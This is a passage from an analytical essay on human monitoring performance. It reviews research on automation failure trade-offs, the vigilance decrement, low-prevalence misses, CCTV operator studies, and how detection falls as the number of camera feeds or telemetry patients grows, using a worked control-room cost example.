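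Wickens and colleagues doubt that eight crews per condition were enough to reveal a difference, and they object that the article does not report its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A rough calculation supports them. With eight crews each trying two versions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences between versions, which is a very large effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that null results are informative too, and that the effect is probably trivial outside the laboratory. The effect may be trivial, but a non-significant result from a few crews can't distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. A Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit each hypothesis, would at least show how strongly they favour "no effect". Low power also cannot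 explain why awareness rose. Small samples are a problem for Wickens and colleagues' side of the debate too, since its best-known laboratory result comes from groups of 14 students.

Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that nobody measured routine performance. Without that measurement, an experiment cannot show that a benefit in routine performance goes together with a loss in handling failures. This objection is correct but minor, because only the loss is disputed, and an experimenter can test for that alone.

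The reply shows that the simulator study did not refute the trade-off. It offers hardly any new evidence that the trade-off affects professionals, apart from the ratings and a remark that aviation accident reports often cite the same factors. Wickens and colleagues conclude that whether the trade-off applies to complex workplaces is an open question. This is much more modest than the claim in the meta-analysis that conventional wisdom was now statistical wisdom.

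### What counts as a failure of automation

The objection about the valve raised a question of definition. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the failure of automation either too narrowly or too broadly to tell which failures are a fair test. They examine three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition and propose a classification. Its main categories would look like this in a control room:

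| Category | What goes wrong | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function | The server that scores the clips loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs, but something it depends on misleads it, or conditions are outside its design | A dirty lens makes people look like shadows, and the software gives them low scores |
| Breakdown of interaction | The automation does what its designers intended, but people cannot tell what that is | The software switches to a storm setting that ignores slow movement, and no display shows it |

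A further group covers mistakes by people and organisations, such as switching the automation off by accident or training staff badly.

The crash of Asiana flight 214 shows why a narrow definition of failure is awkward. The autothrottle worked as its designers intended in the mode it was in, so by that definition nothing failed. Most experiments use a much simpler failure, in which a function suddenly stops working for no apparent reason or the advice is wrong at random. Students in these experiments can learn only how often the automation fails, whereas real operators can often learn which conditions it handles badly, such as rain.

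Research on driving seems just as narrow in its own way. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events from that literature into the classification. Most involved a hidden or surprising mode, and only two studies used a systemic failure. If people respond differently to different failures, an average over the published experiments mainly describes how they respond to failures that are easy to stage.

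Even with this classification, the nuclear experiment may not be a fair test of the trade-off. If the stuck valve had misled the procedure system into giving wrong guidance, that would have been a systemic failure and a fair test. If the system went on giving good guidance, as Wickens and colleagues assume, it did not fail in any sense relevant to the trade-off. Defining failure too broadly is also a problem, because almost every accident would then count as evidence about automation. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept when researchers draw the boundaries of the system more widely.

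*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), a commentary by Mumaw, shifts the question to display design. It argues that the specialist's main job is to specify how a display shows the state and behaviour of the automation, whether it has failed or is working as designed. This is surely the right remedy in the storm example, where a line of text on the screen would prevent most of the trouble. It helps less with the dirty lens, because a display cannot report a fault that the software has not detected. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024) proposes a complementary classification of the errors.

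These categories of failure are more useful for planning experiments than for settling the dispute, because nobody has yet shown that people cope better with some than with others. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and are studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures in a simulator.

### Newer experiments and the missing test

More recent work on nuclear procedures leaves the disagreement about awareness unresolved. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures, of which the computer-based ones were the most automated. At the high level of automation, performance was good and mental workload was lower, but situation awareness fell. The trade-off predicts this fall, but Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite with a similar kind of aid. The two experiments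 used different procedures and measured awareness differently, and either difference could explain the contradiction.

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied workload in a simulated nuclear emergency with two levels of automation. This kind of experiment is more relevant to the benefits of automation than to the effects of its failure. No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced the 2014 one, so its nine experiments on manual recovery are still the main quantitative evidence for the loss in manual performance.

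A better test would need professionals doing their own work, at least two degrees of automation, and a failure of the automation itself. It would also need a measure of routine performance and many more than eight crews. Such experiments are expensive because licensed crews are scarce and full-scope simulators are usually needed for other work.

A control room can run a smaller version itself. The company would first record how well two groups of staff find incidents and choose responses without help. One group would then work with the screening design for some months and the other with automatic dispatch. After that, the company would shut the software down for part of a shift to test manual recovery. On another day, it would let the software miss some staged incidents without warning, to test whether anyone notices that recovery is necessary. The difference between the groups, converted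 into money, would be a rough estimate of *L* for that control room. The published experiments do not provide an estimate.

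## Whether detection falls with time on watch

When a control room has no screening software, or the software breaks down, somebody has to watch the feeds unaided. Bainbridge took the limit of about half an hour for such work from Norman Mackworth, whose 1940s experiments are still the starting point for most claims about how long a watch should last.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, these observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem.

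He reduced the job to watching a pointer on a blank dial. The pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two, and observers had to report the double jumps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 double jumps per half hour, or 0.7% of the pointer's 1,800 movements. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes, or 1%. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half hours with a half-hour break between them.

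In the two-hour watch, observers detected about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Nearly all of the decline occurred by the second half hour. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which is a strong word for ten percentage points, although the share of missed signals rose from 16% to 28%. Performance recovered completely after a half-hour break.

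Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. One group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour with a message to try harder. Another group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this warning had no effect.

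Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to plot the results of 37 later studies on a single graph. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger when the observer had to follow something that moved, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He also complained that the decline was "more presumed than established". Few researchers had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and many had averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

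### Two reasons for missing more

A fall in detection can come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter response criterion. Suppose that a guard starts a watch with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93. An hour later the hit rate is 75%. What this means depends on the false alarms:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
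|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | +0.18 |
| Later, if false alarms have fallen too | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | +0.69 |
| Later, if false alarms have not changed | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | +0.49 |

If false alarms have fallen to 2%, the guard has mainly become stricter. With d′ still at 2.93, a false-alarm rate of 2% would give a hit rate of 81%, so the stricter criterion accounts for nine of the 15 lost points and a slight loss of sensitivity for the other six. If false alarms are still at 5%, the whole loss comes from lower sensitivity. The measure c rises even then, which can be misleading, because c is the distance of the guard's cut-off from the midpoint between the average event and the average non-event. When the two averages move closer together, the midpoint moves, although the cut-off has stayed where it was relative to the non-events.

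The two kinds of decline have different financial effects. Suppose staff judge all 10,000 of the day's clips without software. At the rates in the first row, they find nine of the ten incidents and send guards on about 500 pointless trips. At the rates in the second row, they miss 1.5 more incidents a day, which costs £7,500 at £5,000 each, but make 300 fewer pointless trips, which saves £15,000 at £50 each. The company therefore saves £7,500 a day overall. At the rates in the third row, it loses £7,500 on missed incidents and saves almost nothing on trips. A hospital, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, would have reason to worry about both kinds of decline.

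### Event rate and memory

The first psychologists to apply signal detection theory to long watches disagreed about which kind of decline they were seeing. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that observers became stricter about reporting signals. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell. Their observers watched a clock hand for brief pauses and had to attend far more often than Broadbent and Gregory's did. Two years later, Jane Mackworth used flashes of light instead and found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

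Raja Parasuraman, who later helped devise the four stages of automation, sorted the published experiments with Davies. They concluded that sensitivity falls only when two conditions are met together. Events have to come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. Psychologists call a task that requires this comparison successive. An example is noticing that a gate is open slightly wider than before. In a simultaneous task, such as seeing a person beside a fence, everything needed for the judgment is present at once.

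Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and they had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and speed, so people became less willing to report a signal in every condition. Sensitivity (d′) also declined, but only in the fast successive task.

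This tidy result did not last. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, all from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many that met neither or only one of Parasuraman's requirements. See and colleagues found that it also mattered whether the signal was a physical change, such as a brighter light, or a symbol, such as the digit zero. Their statistical model predicted the following as the rate rose from five to 60 events a minute:

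| | Signal is a physical change | Signal is a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive task** | Loss grows from near zero to about 1.0 | Loss shrinks slightly |
| **Simultaneous task** | Loss shrinks slightly | Loss grows from near zero to about 0.5 |

The cell that Parasuraman identified is still the worst. But nobody has a good explanation for the whole pattern, and a three-way interaction like this could easily look different in another set of studies.

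At ten seconds per clip, the control room's staff see six clips a minute, far fewer than in the fast laboratory tasks. On this evidence, they should mostly become stricter about what they report as the watch goes on. The event rate is harder to define when a guard watches live pictures of a car park, because they are not divided into separate events.

### When false alarms are too rare to count

Some of the sensitivity losses in the meta-analysis may not be real. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. When observers become stricter about reporting a signal, only their hits visibly decline, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if their actual sensitivity is unchanged.

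The error can be large. Suppose an observer sees 100 non-events early in the watch and 100 late, and raises no false alarms in either period, while the hit rate falls from 90% to 75%. The usual correction counts zero out of 100 as about 0.5%, so d′ appears to fall from 3.86 to 3.25. But the observer's true false-alarm rate might have fallen from 0.5% to 0.07%, in which case d′ has not changed. A sample of 100 non-events is too small to distinguish these two rates. In simulations by McCarley and colleagues, A′, another common measure of sensitivity, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though they kept the true sensitivity constant.

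Thomson and his colleagues tested their argument by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included a few lures, words for two-legged or legless creatures, which attracted more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers pooled all the non-targets. When they compared the targets only with the lures, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity.

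Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature. Parasuraman's experiment with sounds, for instance, used graded confidence ratings and found a loss in one task and none in the others, a pattern that a floor effect in false alarms would not obviously produce. Klein and Feltmate nevertheless want researchers to sort the tasks again using methods that rule out the artefact. In effect, they concede that the size of the effect in the 1995 meta-analysis is no longer reliable.

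### Why detection falls

The oldest explanation of the vigilance decrement, as Grier and colleagues (2003) summarise it, is that watching is tedious but easy, so the observer has too little to do and becomes drowsy. They point out that observers rate the work as very demanding on NASA's standard workload questionnaire. These ratings count against the claim that the work is easy, but less clearly against boredom as a cause, since staying alert in front of a dull screen is also hard work.

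Many researchers prefer resource depletion theory, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of mental energy. Others think the supply stays the same but shifts from the task to other thoughts. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) supports this second theory, although people's minds may also wander because they are tired. Both theories predict that sensitivity (d′) gradually falls, so observing that fall does not show which theory is right.

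Attention may also lapse completely for a moment because of a noise, a daydream or a few seconds of sleep. The observer then answers without having seen the event at all, rather than after seeing it unclearly.

Changing expectations could explain the decline without any failure of attention. In most experiments, people practise with signals that are much more common than in the real test. They start the watch expecting too many signals and report too many, then become stricter about what they report as they learn how rare signals are. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. If he was right, the training causes part of the decline, and a guard who has known for years that almost nothing happens at night should show a smaller decline.

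To separate these mechanisms, researchers now vary the strength of the signal and plot the share of "yes" answers against it. The resulting psychometric curve is normally S-shaped. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain how to read it in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because the observer requires a stronger signal. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its upper end, because an observer who is not looking misses even the most obvious signal. Guessing raises the lower end. Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate these four effects, because they provide only two numbers.

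McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last parts of a watch. They found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last part. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the same analysis to 553 people who had done a different task. They also found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that sensitivity fell in the earlier experiment because people had to remember a standard and their memory of it faded. Parasuraman had said something similar about successive tasks.

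Later results mostly agree with the larger study. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, the stricter criterion and the lapses accounted for most of the decline. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether each picture in a continuous stream appeared for a short or a long time. Their criterion became stricter over time, and d′ did not change significantly. They also more often failed to answer, but this did not explain the shift. Both papers are conference posters, so their methods have had less scrutiny than a journal article's.

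Gyles and colleagues used a task more like office work than watching radar. Their 180 participants imagined that they were monitoring a computer network, and every 1.5 seconds they had to judge from four numbers whether the activity was malicious. After 12 minutes, the hit rate had hardly changed. According to the model, participants became slightly better at estimating the numbers, but their lapse rate rose from 5% to 7% and the share of lapses in which they guessed "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. Lapses therefore caused them to miss an estimated 1.5% of the attacks at the beginning (5% × 30%) and 3.1% at the end (7% × 44%). The watch was short and attacks were frequent (one in five screens), so the experiment is weak evidence about a night shift.

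None of this refutes depletion, but the theory now has less to explain. It also doesn't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call improved people's detection without giving them any rest. A supporter could answer that they had some energy left and the call made them use it, but then their willingness to use it mattered more than how much they had. This is roughly Hancock's view that observers sensibly reduce their effort in a bad job. His claim that designers cause the decrement is harder to accept in full. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders detected 57% of targets in the first period of about four minutes and 40% in the third, although that task was also imposed on them.

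Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover everything, which seems right. In a control room, the best-supported causes (a stricter criterion and lapses) respond to fairly cheap measures. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Feedback on performance also helps, according to Klein and Feltmate, although guards seldom receive any about events they missed.

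### Rare events are easy to miss from the start

A guard can miss many incidents even if detection does not decline during the watch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It depends on how often targets appear rather than on time on watch, so more breaks would not prevent it.

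In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36% between groups. People who saw fewer targets had fewer hits and also fewer false alarms. During the watch, the criterion became slightly stricter, especially where targets were rare, and d′ did not change. If Craig was right about expectation, the decline over time is partly an effect of how rare targets are, because detection falls while observers learn how rarely they occur. Base rates cannot be the whole explanation, however, because *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that detection also fell among 56 people for whom 10 to 20% of the pictures were targets.

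The control room's base rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's baggage experiment. Researchers can hardly reproduce this rate in a laboratory, because showing one person 100 targets would take 100,000 pictures, or almost 42 hours at 1.5 seconds each. Most vigilance experiments therefore use signals that are far too common, and they probably underestimate how many events a real guard misses in the first five minutes.

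Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, radiologists read the same mammograms twice, once in a test where half showed cancer and once mixed into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the cancers in the test and 30% in ordinary work.

### Working observers

The largest field study of time on watch also comes from breast screening. In 2024 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported on 360 experts in England who had read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the readers worked through a session, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly, so their accuracy improved. This is very different from Mackworth's results with the clock. Among other advantages, the readers could look at each mammogram for as long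 as they needed, whereas Mackworth's observers had to catch a double jump that was over in a second.

Camera operators are in a position between the two, since the picture moves on but most incidents last longer than a second. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 people who watched cameras for a living and asked them to report four kinds of behaviour. For the operators as a whole, detection did not decline. The researchers then tested 31 novices and divided the operators by the type of surveillance they did at work:

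| Group | Detection over 90 minutes |
|---|---|
| Novices | Declined |
| Operators in general surveillance | Declined |
| Operators in specialist surveillance | Steady for the first hour, then rose |

The operators showed no overall decline because two opposite trends averaged out. The specialists may have improved because of their experience, or because their employers select people who are good at watching. The division into two small groups came after the first results, so the rise in the last half hour needs to be replicated before anyone bases a shift pattern on it.

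Overall, the 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms, which together point to poor sensitivity. Preventing a vigilance decrement as large as Mackworth's would raise a company's detection rate by about ten percentage points, but its operators could be missing 50% of targets. The company would probably do better to start with training, camera positions and picture quality.

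Donald and Donald (2015), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, looked at how the same 73 people behaved during the video. Most alternated between watching and visibly losing interest, and those who lost interest detected less. Almost a quarter lost interest within the first half hour but a third never did, so an average curve for the whole group would describe few of its members.

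The study also differed from real work. Operators who know they are being tested have a reason to stay awake, and the test lasted 90 minutes, a small part of a shift. It also had to include enough incidents to measure detection, so incidents were presumably far more common than on an ordinary night.

### The claim about 20 minutes

Security companies and their critics often repeat that people who watch cameras stop being effective after about 20 minutes. A well-known version appears in a guide to school security that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the US Department of Justice in 1999. Green wrote that most people's attention has fallen well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes. She referred to experiments at Sandia some 20 years earlier, but the guide gives no detection rates from them.

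The number does have some basis in laboratory research. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 analysis by Teichner for the finding that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Fiona Donald's *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance* cites a different paper for the statement that performance begins to decrease after 20 to 35 minutes. The two descriptions disagree about whether the decline ends or begins in that period. Readers of the second can easily conclude that a guard performs well for 20 minutes and then fails.

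Neither version justifies saying that detection "fails". Mackworth's observers still detected more than 70% of signals after two hours. Donald also mentions a trade press claim that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes, but calls it anecdotal because nobody had linked it to detection. The study by Donald, Donald and Thatcher is the most direct test among working camera operators, and it found no decline in 90 minutes for the operators as a group.

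Rotating guards every 20 minutes may still be sensible, because it is cheap and performance recovers after a break. But it would prevent less of the decline in detection than its supporters expect. If half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, that half has already happened before each guard is relieved.

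## Whether detection falls as the number of feeds grows

A guard who has just come back from a break can still miss an incident because they were looking at another feed when it happened. More breaks would not prevent such misses, which depend on how many feeds the guard has, how long incidents stay visible and how the guard divides time between feeds.

### How often each feed needs a look

In the 1960s the engineering psychologist John Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering to calculate how many instruments one person can watch. If a signal contains no changes faster than W cycles a second, anyone who measures it about 2W times a second can reconstruct all of it, including what happened between the measurements. Senders treated each look at an instrument as one measurement. A needle that swings back and forth no faster than once every ten seconds has a W of 0.1, so it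 needs 0.2 looks a second, or one every five seconds.

Looks also take time. If a look at one feed lasts D seconds, that feed takes up a share 2W × D of the observer's time. The shares of all the feeds together cannot exceed the whole:

2W₁D₁ + 2W₂D₂ + 2W₃D₃ + … ≤ 1

Suppose that each feed needs a one-second look every 20 seconds, which corresponds to a W of 0.025. Each feed then takes 5% of the observer's time. Sixteen feeds take 80%, 20 take all of it, and 25 would take 125%. An observer with 25 feeds can therefore look at each one only once every 25 seconds, so an incident that stays visible for 20 seconds has a one-in-five chance of beginning and ending between two looks.

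More generally, if an observer looks at N feeds in turn for one second each, and an incident stays visible for T seconds, the chance that at least one look falls on it is about T/N, or 1 if T is larger than N. In this model, adding feeds only uses up the observer's spare time until N reaches T, after which detection falls in inverse proportion to N. With the control room's 200 feeds and incidents of 20 seconds, a single guard would look at the right picture in time for only 10% of incidents. Ten guards, each watching 20 feeds, could cover every incident, but only if they had no other duties.

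Senders tested the idea on people who watched several dials at once. The participants looked more often at dials whose needles moved faster, roughly as the model predicts, but they looked at slow dials more often than they needed to and at fast dials less often than they needed to.

Camera pictures differ from dials, so 20 is not a recommended limit. Movement at the edge of vision can attract a guard's eye without a deliberate look, and two neighbouring cameras may both show the same burglar. But one second is very little time to check a busy street, and moving the eyes between pictures also takes time. The model is more useful for separating incidents the guard did not look at from those the guard looked at but did not recognise. Training and better pictures can improve recognition, but they do little for incidents that nobody looked at.

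### Prison yards and town centres

A. H. Tickner and E. C. Poulton carried out the best-known direct test in 1973. Their observers monitored pictures from prison cameras, with a great deal of movement in them, and had to detect suspicious events. As Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) report in *Looking for trouble*, accuracy hardly changed between four monitors and nine but was much lower with 16:

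| Monitors | Events detected | Sampling model, with the assumptions below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 84% |
| 9 | 84% | 84% |
| 16 | 64% | 63% |

The last column assumes that the observer looks at each monitor for one second in a fixed order, that events stay visible for 12 seconds, and that the observer recognises 84% of the events he or she looks at. With 16 monitors, the observer looks at 12/16, or 75%, of the events and recognises 84% of those, which is 63% of all events. The close match is weak evidence for the model, because two freely chosen numbers can easily reproduce three results. But it does show that running out of time would be enough to explain a sudden drop between nine and 16 monitors, without a special explanation such as mental overload.

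Hit rates alone also don't show whether observers with 16 monitors had lower sensitivity or a stricter response criterion, since an observer who only glimpses something might reasonably decide not to report it.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar decline in 1997 with scenes from town centres, where observers detected fewer targets as the display showed more scenes. In interviews for a related project, half of the camera operators said they were comfortable with up to four screens at once, and 82% were confident only with 16 or fewer. Confidence is a poor substitute for measured detection, but the operators' answers are consistent with the experiments.

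Guidelines for control rooms rest largely on these two pieces of work. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, surveyed the literature for a group of Dutch companies and public bodies. Most publications gave a maximum of 16 pictures for one operator, but the recommendations varied with the task:

| Task | Recommended maximum for one operator |
|---|---|
| General surveillance, little movement in the pictures | 16 pictures |
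| General surveillance, considerable movement | 9 pictures |
| Surveillance in American public transport | 10 screens, fewer if they are busy |
| Scanning for targets that the operator must not miss | 1 active screen, with the others blank until an alarm |

Sixteen feeds is a popular limit, which is a little odd because Tickner and Poulton's observers missed more than a third of the events at that number, the largest tested. For busy pictures, a limit of nine fits their results much better. Tickner and Poulton tested nothing between nine and 16, so their results can't show whether the drop in detection begins at ten or at 15.

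Schreibers and colleagues were disappointed to find that the literature offers many considerations about the number and arrangement of screens but no hard evidence. In one field trial they describe, ten traffic operators found objects on the hard shoulder of a road more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, when they saw one picture at a time than when the screen showed four. The added reliability is worth the delay when the object is a broken-down car, which stays where it is, but a slower search could lose more than it gains when the target is a thief who is gone in 20 seconds.

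### The count of scenes and the amount in them

A display of nine cameras is larger than a single picture, has gaps, shows unrelated places, and contains more things to look at. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017), in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, ran five experiments to test which of these differences makes the task harder.

The experiment used the flicker paradigm. A photograph of a city centre appears for half a second, followed by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the same photograph with one object removed, such as a van or a chimney, and then another blank. The cycle repeats until the participant finds the change. The blanks stop the disappearance from attracting the eye at once, so people notice the change only if they are attending to the right object. The time they take therefore measures how long their attention needed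 to get there.

In the first experiment, 15 students searched displays of one, four or nine photographs, only one of which contained a change. They had four and a half minutes for each display. They found 99% of the changes in single photographs, 92% with four and 73% with nine. The difference was larger after 100 seconds, when they had found almost all the changes in single photographs, about 70% with four and about half with nine.

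The second experiment separated the effects of the display's size, its division into windows, and the amount it showed. Another 15 students searched the same scene as a small picture, as a picture with four times the area, and as a large picture cut into four separate windows. They found about 92% of the changes each time, so neither the size nor the gaps affected detection. When they saw only the quarter of the scene that contained the change, at the same size as the small picture, they found 100% because the quarter had less in it.

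It also made no detectable difference whether the four windows of a display came from one scene, from four city centres, or from a motorway, an airport, a car park and a city centre. Stainer and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absence of an effect in a group of 15. But if switching between unrelated places made performance much worse by itself, the effect should have shown up here.

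The fourth experiment is probably the most relevant to control rooms. Before half of the displays, a grey rectangle appeared for half a second to mark the photograph that would change. With this cue, the 12 participants found every change and were no slower with nine photographs on the screen than with one.

The importance of an object also strongly affected how quickly people noticed its removal. Eight people had clicked on the five most interesting places in each photograph. The researchers then removed either an object that at least six of the eight had chosen or one that nobody had. The 24 participants noticed a missing interesting object among nine photographs faster than a missing uninteresting one among four, and the gap between the two kinds of object widened as the number of photographs grew. With more to search, people apparently spend their time on what seems to matter, which most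 delays their detection of other changes.

A rule such as "no more than 16 cameras" therefore limits the wrong thing, because sixteen pictures of empty corridors may contain less to search than four of a railway station. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (*Searching for threat*, 2009) likewise name both the complexity and the number of screens as strong influences on performance in the laboratory. A better limit would account for how much is happening in each picture, but there seems to be no accepted unit for that.

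The task with the photographs was very different from surveillance, however. The participants were students, and every display contained a change. The blanks made the task harder than real surveillance by removing the movement that would normally help a guard notice an intruder. But the task was also easier, because the missing van kept disappearing and reappearing for four and a half minutes, and most burglars aren't in view for that long.

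### Heart traces in a hospital

Hospitals have a similar problem. Many patients with heart trouble wear sensors that send their heart rhythm to a central station, where a technician or nurse watches the traces. Each watcher has between 16 and 72 patients, depending on the hospital, according to Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, an entry in a register of clinical trials.

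Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses from cardiac units to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. Most of the traces were recordings of real patients. One belonged to a simulated patient who at some point went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient will die without rapid treatment. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work.

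Watchers took significantly longer to respond to the fibrillation as the number of patients rose. The goal was to report it in under 20 seconds, and watchers with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than any other group. Recognition of less critical events also declined as the number of patients rose.

This trial is better evidence than the camera experiments in several respects. The participants did this work for a living and had other duties, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the slower people ended up with more patients. But the 42 participants were split into five groups of eight or nine, so the exact point at which performance drops is uncertain. AHRQ PSNet, an American website on patient safety, cites research that puts the danger above 40 patients. That is consistent with the trial, which tested no patient loads between 40 and 48.

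Cardiovascular Business reports that one technician in the Cleveland Clinic's central monitoring unit watched up to 48 patients, with lead technicians on site to supervise and help interpret the traces. The trial's watchers did worst at that load. The unit sent 410,534 notifications to nursing units over 13 months, or more than 1,000 a day. This shows that a hospital can run such a service on a large scale, but the clinic did not compare 48 patients per technician with 32, so its results can't establish whether the higher load is as safe.

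Two differences may help explain why people can watch 40 hearts but not 16 prison cameras. At least in ordinary hospital work, the heart monitor sounds an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm, so the watcher does not have to find everything alone. A heart trace is also a simple line that should repeat about once a second, and fibrillation looks nothing like a normal beat. This fits the finding that the amount of information matters more than the number of windows, although nobody designed the two kinds of experiment to be compared.

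The number of feeds is also only part of a watcher's workload. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) staged simulated arrhythmias in working hospital units and found slower responses where nurses felt busier. Experience made no difference to response times. The researchers could not fully separate workload from other differences between the units, so this is weaker evidence than the randomized trial.

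### What camera operators look at

Real control rooms far exceed the recommended limits. A survey of 11 British control rooms, which Stainer and colleagues cite in *Looking for trouble*, found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator and up to 175 pictures on display at once. If each camera needed a one-second look every 20 seconds, 27 cameras would take 135% of an operator's time and 520 would need 26 operators. Schreibers and colleagues describe a control room with 1,100 camera views for three operators, or two at night. The operators switched rapidly between views. After reporting an incident to the police, they turned to other cameras without waiting for the police to arrive, because they felt the other views had gone unwatched for too long.

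A guard cannot look at 500 pictures in turn, and experienced operators do not try to. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators in the control room of Tayside Police in Dundee, which received pictures from about 100 cameras. These appeared on a wall of 47 monitors, some split into four or switching automatically from camera to camera. Each operator also had a "spot monitor", a desk screen that could show any camera. One operator had about ten years' experience and the other about two. Each wore a lightweight eye tracker for 15 minutes during a morning, an afternoon and a night shift.

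Both operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at the spot monitor in every session. The more experienced operator did not look at the wall at all during the morning and night sessions. The other looked at it most in the afternoon, for about 8% of the time. The less experienced operator also moved on from each picture about 35 seconds sooner on average. Their choice of what to watch depended on the time of day. They watched nightclubs closely at night and hardly at all in the middle of the morning, and their choices were most alike at night.

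So the operators watched one feed at a time and chose which of the 100 it should be. Much of their skill seems to lie in that choice. When researchers show people a single video and ask whether the scene will turn violent, ordinary observers do as well as trained operators. The operators' advantage presumably comes from knowing the town well enough to put the right video on the screen.

Laboratory displays can mislead on this question because participants in most experiments get a fixed set of pictures, know nothing about the places in them and have no reason to prefer one picture to another. These experiments measure how well people search when they have no idea where to look. The fourth flicker experiment, which used a grey rectangle to mark the place, shows how much difference it makes to know where to look. However, the rectangle always marked the right place, whereas an operator's expectations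 are not always right.

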